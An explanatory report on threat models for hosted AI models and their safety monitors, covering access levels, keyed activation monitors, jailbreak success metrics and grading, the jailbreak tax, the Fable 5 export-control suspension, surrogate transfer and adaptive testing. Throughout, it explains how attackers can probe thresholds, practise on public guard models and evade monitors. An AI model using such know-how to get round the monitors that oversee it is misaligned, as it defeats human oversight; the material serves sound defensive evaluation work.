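# Threat models for hosted generative models and their safety monitors

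## Hosted models, safety monitors and threat models

A hosted model is an AI model that people can use only through the interface of the company that runs it. A person or program sends a prompt over the internet, and the company's servers compute a response and send it back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's machines. ChatGPT works this way, as do the paid interfaces that software firms use to build language models into their own products.

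Large providers run safety monitors alongside their hosted models. A safety monitor is a system that inspects prompts, responses or the model's internal values as the model runs, and can flag an exchange for later review or block it immediately. How much protection it gives depends on who is attacking. A monitor that stops a curious customer with one free account may do little against a funded team that can practise on its own copy of the monitor. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend, and what the defender must protect and can do.

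### One request from start to finish

The researcher Ilia Shumailov argued in a talk that the interface of a hosted model hides a layered pipeline of models, third-party components and opaque dependencies, rather than a single function that takes in text and returns text. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues on a November 2025 seminar, summarises the talk. In a typical chat service, a request passes through about five stages.

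A request to a hosted model arrives through an account, so the provider can consider the account's history before anything reads the prompt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update on the GPT-6 Astra model, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The provider then checks the prompt itself. Microsoft, whose cloud hosts OpenAI's models among others, evaluates both prompts and responses for harmful content in real time and filters them at configured thresholds.

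The prompt then reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. While the model computes, the provider can also read its activations, the intermediate values inside the network. OpenAI added classifiers that work on activations to the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to detect cyber abuse. The response can be checked too. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how OpenAI blocks any response that its filters find unsafe and starts an automated review and, when needed, a human one.

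The log comes last. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company uses classifier results on prompts and responses in a wider search for patterns of abuse. If it finds signs of recurring abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's exchanges for review, usually by AI models and by employees where necessary. For customers who obtain an exemption, Microsoft stores nothing for human review, though automated review may continue. A provider that could keep everything may therefore have promised some customers that it won't, and a security claim that relies on people reading the log later does not cover those accounts.

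| Stage | What the provider has | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Usage history, perhaps a risk rating | Nothing, unless the provider restricts the account |
| Input check | A score for the prompt and the threshold for action | Nothing, or an error |
| Model | Weights and activations | A response or a refusal |
| Output check | A score for the response | The response, or a block in its place |
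| Log | Stored exchanges, flags, reviewers' findings | Nothing, until a warning or a suspension |

An attacker can learn only from the feedback in the right-hand column, which arrives at different speeds. A blocked response is immediate, but other feedback is slower. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly hits high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Some monitors give the user no feedback. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, study monitors that flag misuse silently so that the provider can review successful attacks afterwards and repair its defences.

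### What changes when users can download the weights

Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model themselves. Most of the table above then no longer applies. There is no account or log, and the user can leave out any input or output check. The published model still has its training to refuse some requests, but that isn't secure either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attacks in which people with control of a model's parameters train the refusals away. The developer also can't recall a copy once it is out, whereas the operator of a hosted service can tighten a threshold for every user at once.

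The two arrangements overlap. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples. Vassilev and colleagues count this as a form of control over the model, even though the host keeps the weights. Hosting companies also commonly serve openly released models such as Qwen and Kimi, according to Aremu and colleagues. An attacker on such a service can study the public original for as long as they like. The deployed version may differ from it, for example because the host has fine-tuned or compressed it, but the attacker still has a large advantage over someone attacking a wholly private model.

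### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Capabilities include a budget of queries, money or computing time. The paper is mainly about image classifiers, but its reason for requiring a stated threat model applies anywhere. Without one, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute by imagining a stronger attacker. The threat model also limits what counts as a successful attack. If a defence is claimed to resist changes to an image up to a certain size, defeating it with a different sort of change is useful research but doesn't break the defence.

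The NIST taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is the usual reference for standard attack categories. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by four goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to disrupt the service for other people. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system misperform in a way that suits the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts restricted information, such as training data, private documents or the weights. The fourth goal, misuse enablement, is specific to generative models and means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

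Most safety monitors address one attacker goal, misuse enablement. The attacker in this case is a customer, the model does what that customer asks, and any harm falls on somebody outside the conversation.

Vassilev and colleagues also list what an attacker may control. Query access, which comes with any account, lets an attacker send prompts and receive responses. Resource control lets them influence documents or web pages that the model will read while it works. Training data control can let them plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Model control lets them change the model's parameters.

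### Four kinds of access

Researchers use terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" to describe how much of a system an attacker can see, but usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues define the terms by how much the attacker knows about the whole system. For a hosted service, it helps to define them by the attacker's access to each component separately, because an attacker may know exactly how a monitor works and still be unable to query it.

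- **White-box access** is access to a component's weights and internal values. Analysts often assume it even where it is unlikely, in order to test the worst case.
- **Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs to a component and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access** is partial inside knowledge. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks, gives as examples the architecture, some of the training settings, or the public model from which the provider started.
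- **No-box access** is knowledge of how a component works without any ability to query the deployed copy.

Some black-box interfaces return only text, while others also return the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, which give an attacker far more information. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, separates attackers who can query the target and adjust from those who get no practice before the final attempt. In practice, rate limits, fees and the fear of attracting attention constrain attackers who query the target. As an example of unconstrained querying, the survey describes a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the parameters stay hidden but queries are free and unlimited.

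*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) uses the more recent term "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target model, knows only the general family it belongs to, and has some data similar to its training data. Aremu and colleagues apply the idea to monitors.

A statement such as "the attacker has black-box access" is incomplete for a hosted service, which has at least two components to attack. For example, a provider might keep its model private but check responses with a publicly available guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The attacker then has black-box access to the model and white-box access to the monitor. If the model is public and the monitor is private, the attacker's access is reversed. Aremu and colleagues specify the attacker's access to each component separately. Their attacker can send unlimited queries to the deployed model and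 knows everything about its base model, but can neither query the monitor nor see its decisions.

That last condition depends on what the provider does with a flag. If the monitor blocks responses in real time, users can see each block, which gives an attacker black-box access to the monitor even if the provider didn't intend it. If the monitor only writes to a log, users don't see its verdicts. A service can have both kinds of monitor, as Microsoft's does, and its threat model then needs a separate entry for each.

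The same separation matters when reading test results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are there to prevent.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's jailbreak evaluations leave out the classifiers and other safeguards of the live service, so these figures measure only the model's own refusals, which are one layer of several. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's would not give a reliable figure for the whole service, because it assumes that the two fail independently. An odd phrasing that gets past one language model may well get past another, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems may have failures that correlate with those of the models they monitor.

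### Kerckhoffs's principle

A defender has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a cipher works, so that only the key, a short piece of information that can be changed, has to stay secret. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Designs leak, and replacing a leaked design across an army is slow and expensive, while issuing a new key is not.

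Machine-learning researchers adopted the principle while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier that contains a secret block. The attacker knows the architecture and training data and can observe the outputs, but has no direct access to the block. A year later, Carlini and colleagues made the principle a general rule for evaluating defences, arguing that it is unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret, even against attackers with only black-box access. They allowed small secrets if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can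 subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector.

Much of what a hosted service keeps private meets these conditions poorly. If a large model's weights are stolen, the provider cannot replace them as it would a password. A blocking threshold is easy to change, but someone who sees every block can estimate it by trial and error.

Aremu and colleagues tried to build a monitor with a proper key. They fine-tuned a model so that its activations align with a secret, randomly chosen direction whenever a response violates the provider's policy, and the monitor measures that alignment. An attacker who knows the whole method but lacks the key has to prepare attacks on surrogates, which are copies with different keys. Attacks prepared this way evaded each of the conventional monitors in the comparison at least 79% of the time. The keyed monitor cut that rate by more than half, though a sound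 cipher does far better against an attacker without the key. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so defences tend to rest on experiments and remain open to new attacks.

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, in which everything is public except one seed that determines the lists of words the model favours. A forger has to learn those lists from marked text, which the service continually supplies. Whether the secret counts as non-extractable therefore depends on how much text the forger can collect.

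### True and false positives

A monitor can miss harmful exchanges and flag harmless ones. On a hypothetical day, a service handles 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful exchanges | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Harmless exchanges are so much more common that they account for 99 of the day's 179 flags, more than half, despite the low false-positive rate.

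A true-positive rate or false-positive rate means little by itself. For example, a monitor that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. Most monitors compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a fair comparison fixes one and measures the other. Aremu and colleagues calibrate each threshold on harmless exchanges to a false-positive rate of 1%, then measure the evasion rate, the share of harmful responses that go unflagged. The evasion rate is ε = Pr[D(π, x) = 0 | x ∈ H], where D(π, x) = 0 means that monitor D does not flag response x to prompt π, and H is the set of harmful responses. It is 20% in the table above. This figure applies only to the mix of harmful exchanges used to measure it, because clumsy requests are much easier to catch than ones that an attacker has tuned against a surrogate.

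### A sample threat model

An example threat model, with arbitrary numbers, covers a chat service with a private model. The attacker wants to get detailed, usable content that violates the provider's policy, without being blocked or flagged. The attacker can use up to ten ordinary accounts, $5,000 and 10,000 requests. The attacker has black-box access to the model, which returns only text, and to the real-time filter, because every block is visible. A second monitor reads activations and silently flags exchanges in the log. The attacker has no-box access to this monitor, knows its design and can train surrogates, but does not have its secret key and never sees its verdicts. Stealing weights, bribing staff and tampering with training data are out of scope. The provider can read every prompt, response and activation, keeps logs for all accounts, and may block responses, suspend accounts and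 change the key. It may flag at most 1% of harmless exchanges across both monitors, and must keep the service accurate, fast and cheap enough that legitimate users stay.

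## What counts as a successful attack

The attacker in the sample threat model succeeds by getting detailed, usable content without triggering a block or a flag. Researchers who test hosted models often set a lower or higher bar, and that choice largely determines the success rate they report. The four common criteria are one harmful answer, a harmful answer that no monitor flags, a universal jailbreak, and real help to a capable wrongdoer.

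### One set of results, four success rates

Suppose a tester has five jailbreaks and 20 harmful requests from one domain, such as cyberattacks. The tester tries every jailbreak once on every request, which makes 100 attempts. The results in this table are invented.

| Jailbreak | Harmful answers (out of 20) | Harmful and unflagged | Harmful and of real help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16 | 2 | 1 |
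| B | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 3 |

A tester who tries five jailbreaks on each of 20 requests makes 100 attempts. If one harmful answer counts as a success and 40 attempts produce one, the attack success rate is 40%. The tester could also count by request. If at least one jailbreak produces a harmful answer for 18 of the 20 requests, the rate is 90%. This figure better describes an attacker who has all five jailbreaks and can keep trying.

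If the answer must also go unflagged, the success rate falls from 40% to 12%. The ranking also changes. Attack A gets harmful answers most often, but the monitor catches nearly all of them, so attack B is better for an attacker who wants to keep their account. If an attacker needs only one answer and doesn't mind losing the account, a flag that is only logged won't stop them, and 40% is closer to the real risk.

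A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the tester counts jailbreaks instead of attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four companies' models by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets the threshold at 75% of a domain's requests. Jailbreak A passes with 16 out of 20, so one jailbreak in five, or 20%, is universal. None would pass a threshold of 85%. None would pass at 75% either if the answers also had to go unflagged, because A gets only two unflagged answers.

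Real help is the strictest condition. It requires a correct answer that gives a capable person something they could not easily have got elsewhere. Three attempts in 100 meet this condition here. Even that low rate may be a concern, because one of the three might supply the step the attacker was missing.

A paper could therefore report the same experiment as a success rate of 90%, 40%, 20%, 12%, 3% or 0%. The right definition of success depends on the harm in the threat model. A company that runs a chat service for children has reason to count every harmful answer, but a company worried about weapons needs to know whether the answers would help anyone build them.

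### How researchers grade the answers

When there are thousands of answers, another language model usually judges whether each one was harmful. Checking for a refusal is not enough, because an answer can open with an apology and then give the dangerous details, or open agreeably and contain nothing useful.

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to give each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how fully the answer complies with the harmful request. The second measures relevance, so that a harmful answer to a different question doesn't count. The third is the share of a checklist of harmful details that the answer includes. The researchers compiled the checklist from a jailbroken open model's answers to the same request. An attempt succeeds only if its answer scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

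To check this grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack systems to test them) labelled 600 attempts by hand. The grader disagreed with them on 84. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the grader on 18. By the final labels, the grader had missed 58 of 246 successful jailbreaks (23.6%) and wrongly counted 8 of 354 failures as successes (2.3%).

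The initial error rates were somewhat higher, at 28.5% and 2.9%. Adjudication could only lower them, because the reviewers did not re-examine the 516 answers on which the grader and the first labeller agreed. The grader and the labeller may both have been wrong about some of those.

The direction of the bias depends on how often attacks really succeed. If the true success rate is p, a grader with these error rates will report about

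0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

The grader reports a success rate of 39% when half of all attempts succeed, and 3% when only 1% do. At the lower rate, failures are so numerous that the small share wrongly counted as successes outnumbers the successes the grader misses. The two errors cancel at a true rate of about 9%, so a grader like this understates the success of attacks on weakly defended models and may overstate it on strongly defended ones.

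The grader misses some successes, so it undercounts universal jailbreaks. If its errors were spread evenly across jailbreaks, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes in the sample and counted no failures as successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the team found jailbreaks that passed the 75% threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Perhaps the misses cluster on vague or partial answers. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, where the grader missed 11.4% of successes.

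The grader's miss rate cannot be calculated for the best-defended models, because the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of them. It included 200 random attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all of which were judged unsuccessful after adjudication.

FAR.AI's labellers were security testers, not chemists or biologists. For technical requests, they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, but no expert checked it. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess how accurate the answers were or how much they would help an attacker. The successes they report are therefore harmful answers as defined in the table's first column, but the share that would be of real help is unknown.

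### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which is one reason a harmful answer may be of little help. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality and introduced a way to measure it. The loss is hard to measure because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and there is often no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers.

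They used school and competition mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, to refuse these subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private, they reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous things, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. Then they ran eight attacks and compared the jailbroken answers with those of the original model. The tax is

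T = (U₀ − U_J) / U₀,

where U₀ is the original model's accuracy and U_J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. A model that falls from 90% correct to 45% has paid a tax of 50%. Refusals don't enter into U_J, which keeps the tax separate from the success rate.

All the attacks got models to answer mathematics questions that they would otherwise have refused, but the worst attack cut accuracy by 92%, while others barely reduced it. A study that counted any answer as a success would have rated them much the same.

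*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the tax persists in stronger models. The researchers, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking live safeguards, including government testers and outsiders whom Anthropic pays to report flaws. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

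Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise the text of a request, because weaker models often could not work out the question. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left them out.

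Averaged over the models, the tax was 21.8% on the question set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which a model works over many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The tax has nearly disappeared for strong models answering biology quiz questions, but long tasks may be different. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they cite this research as showing that the tax disappears as models improve.

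Zhu and colleagues also used 25 harmful biology prompts to measure how often each jailbreak got past the classifier that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Most almost never did. The exception was an automated attack that needs only black-box access. On the three models tested, 92–100% of its exchanges went unblocked, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The sample is small, and an exchange counted as unblocked whether or not the answer was harmful. But the average tax mostly reflects jailbreaks that the classifier would have stopped, whereas an attacker would pick one that works, and here that jailbreak had almost no tax. They recommend that developers not rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right even given the 40% loss on the agentic task.

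### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak took one of the world's most capable hosted models offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests. A few trusted partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners.

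The US government directive required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text that Bloomberg obtained and the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that his access ended at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

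The government's reasons are known mostly through journalists. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it, and that officials said it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but Tom's Hardware quotes him describing his account as what he believed after talking with others.

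Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reports that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic itself inferred that the cause was a jailbreak and that a report it had reviewed was the basis for the directive. An early copy of the statement, preserved by Willison, refers to "the report", which Anthropic later changed to a report that it believed was the basis. By 30 June, after two weeks of talks with the government, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the Amazon report as the cause without that qualification.

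Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had unlocked one kind of behaviour, while thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, which the company defines as one that unblocks a wide range of harmful capabilities. Unlike FAR.AI's definition, this one has no numerical threshold. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release a new model.

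Anthropic also argued that the answers gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company's first statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

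Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to read the Amazon paper, denies that there was a bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and that the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the repairs into test scripts. Repairing faulty code is everyday defensive work, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

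Amazon's result was a successful attack if one harmful answer is enough and exploit code for a known flaw counts as harmful. It was not a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that those answers gave an attacker no real help.

Officials may instead have been asking what else the same technique could extract from a model as capable as this one. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, a harmless demonstration can still reveal a broken safeguard. thezvi rejects the argument in this case but proposes an experiment that would settle it. The experiment would test whether someone using the technique on Fable 5 gets further than someone using weaker models on real,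 unpatched code in which Mythos found an exploitable flaw that those weaker models could not find. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it doesn't answer that question.

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, more than 100 according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and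 the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with industry partners, for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. Assessors judge the gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak that exposed the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

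A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools rates 0, however easy or widely known it is. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding would have rated 0. But under the draft, assessors can raise a rating if they think the formula understates the danger, so officials who feared what the technique might do on harder targets could still have argued for a higher one.

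## What the attacker knows and can query

An attacker who can see how a service responds to early attempts, or practise on a copy of it, is more likely to succeed than one who has to guess. The term "black-box", which researchers often use to describe the attacker's position, covers attackers with very different opportunities.

### Four attackers with black-box access

Four threat models from 2026 show a range of attackers and defenses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, the attacker sends one prompt, gets one response and cannot adjust and try again. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that holds back each response until it has checked the prompt. The attacker can send any text and sees what the service finally returns. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no monitor and instead retrains selected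 neurons so that the model refuses harmful requests more often. Aremu and colleagues (2026) assume a monitor that reads the model's activations and silently flags harmful responses.

| Attacker's access to | *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Yin and colleagues | Behrouzi and colleagues | Aremu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Served model | One prompt, one response | Any prompts; sees the final outcome | Prompts and responses | Unlimited prompts; full knowledge of the public base model |
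| Monitor | No inside knowledge, if there is one | Internals hidden | No monitor | Knows the method and can train copies; cannot query the deployed one |
| Threshold | Unknown | None: each check returns pass or block | No monitor | Knows how the provider sets it; the value depends on the key |
| Secret key | Not specified | No key | No key | Unknown |
| Verdicts | At most one, through the response | Sees a refusal in place of a blocked response | No monitor | Never sees them |

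Verdicts are especially useful to an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker who gets a refusal from Yin and colleagues' service may not know whether the filter or the model refused, but does know that the attempt failed and can change it. If a monitor only writes to a log, the attacker gets the harmful answer whether or not the monitor flags it, and can't tell whether a reviewer will read the exchange later.

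*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see only the final text or label from those who also see the scores behind it. An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a failed attempt came close.

A threat model may also describe a weaker attacker than the service would face. Yin and colleagues assume their attacker can't see the filter's internals, but they publish the full instructions for each part of the filter, which runs on Qwen2.5-72B, a public model. Any reader with enough hardware could build a copy and practise attacking it in private.

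Experiments sometimes test a weaker attacker than the threat model describes. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) describe an attacker who revises prompts over many queries. But they ran each prompt only once, and they tested four defences with the same 20 fixed prompts for each model. Their results therefore cover only an attacker who does not revise prompts after they fail.

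### The case for and against white-box tests

A tester can avoid guessing what an attacker will find out by assuming full access to the weights, activations, thresholds and source code. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because a defence that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand one with less, but the reverse may not hold. The result also remains valid if any of this information leaks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates white-box attackers with published models, insiders and leaked weights, and calls black-box access the most realistic assumption for commercial services.

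White-box tests are also easier to repeat. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, points out that companies may constantly patch hosted models as new attacks appear, which makes results hard to reproduce. A tester who has the weights can rerun the same attack on the same model years later.

Full access can also help testers spot a faulty test. Many white-box attacks use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. These attacks should do at least as well as attacks that use only the model's outputs. If they do worse, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to suspect that the defence is merely hiding its gradients, and to improve the attack.

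The main objection to white-box testing is that a hosted service may never face a white-box attacker. Behrouzi and colleagues argue that white-box attacks test a different security problem. Someone who controls the weights can alter the model directly, whatever method the developer used to teach it to refuse. If every method fails against that attacker, a provider can't use the test to choose between them.

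Network security, where companies use machine learning to detect intruders, offers some support for this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites research by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. They considered simple changes, made without any knowledge of the detector, the most practical attacks. The comparison is limited because outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, whereas anyone can open an account with a chat service. Also, an attacker who used gradients successfully might leave no evidence.

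A white-box test is also a less reliable guide to the worst case for language models than it was for image classifiers. Gradient attacks could almost always break an undefended image classifier, so surviving one was evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that this is no longer true for language models. A prompt can change only by whole words or parts of words, not by tiny amounts as pixels can, and one small change can have unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. A persistent attacker with an ordinary account can therefore still break a model that withstood a gradient attack.

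An attacker with full access can also use text-based attacks, so this doesn't refute Carlini and colleagues' argument. It does mean that a tester can't treat the result of one gradient attack as an upper limit on what attackers can achieve.

A white-box test is most informative when the defence passes. If a monitor withstands strong attacks from someone who knows everything about it, the provider has little to fear from a leak. A failure shows how much damage a leak could do, but not how well the service would hold up while the monitor's details stayed secret. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask anyone proposing a defence for security reasons to model a realistic adversary.

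### Practising on a copy

Many guard models are public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. If a provider uses one of these unmodified, an attacker can test prompts on it offline, unseen by the provider, and then send only the ones that pass.

Aremu and colleagues argue that an evasion found this way transfers perfectly, because a deterministic monitor gives the same verdict on the same text every time. This is true of a monitor that reads only prompts, but if the monitor also reads responses and the served model is private, the attacker can't be sure in advance what text the monitor will read.

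An attacker may not need to test prompts on the monitor beforehand. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard model in Young's comparison, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that the guard models were trained on the public prompts or similar ones. If so, a provider that chose its monitor by benchmark score could greatly overestimate its protection against new phrasings.

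An attacker without an exact copy of the target model can develop attacks on a surrogate. Carlini and colleagues note that inputs that fool one model often fool another, even one with a different architecture and training data. They advise testers to choose a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and suggest trying the original model without its defence. Inputs that fool several surrogates at once are more likely to fool the target.

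That advice is relevant to Behrouzi and colleagues' tests. They say gradient attacks don't directly apply to a hosted model because its users cannot obtain gradients. But all 14 models they retrained have public originals, so an attacker could run a gradient attack on the original and send the resulting prompts to the hosted version. Niloy and Rahaman cite an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred from Vicuna, a public model, succeeded 65.1% of the time against ChatGPT-4.

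Transfer can also fail almost completely. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes attacks on guard models that check images, in which the attacker, perhaps a rival company, alters harmless images so that the guard flags them. These attacks succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time with white-box access, but the same images succeeded only 0.7–3.7% of the time against other guard models. The guards used different components to process images, and a change designed for one component had little effect on the others. These rates can't be applied to jailbreaks, because causing false alarms is a different goal from evading a monitor, but they are a reason not to assume that every surrogate will work.

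### The demand for adaptive tests

Giving a tester access to a defence achieves little unless the tester uses that access to design the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the developer has fully specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence. The following year, Carlini and colleagues called the adaptive evaluation the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. They argued that running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. They also saw no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

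Researchers adopted the advice quickly, at least in form. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no one proposing a defence ran adaptive tests in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They examined 13 defences for machine-learning classifiers, all published at leading conferences, and circumvented every one, even though almost all the developers had run adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

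Tramèr and colleagues found that the attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and relied on known tools, but no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated, because someone has to work out where each defence is weak.

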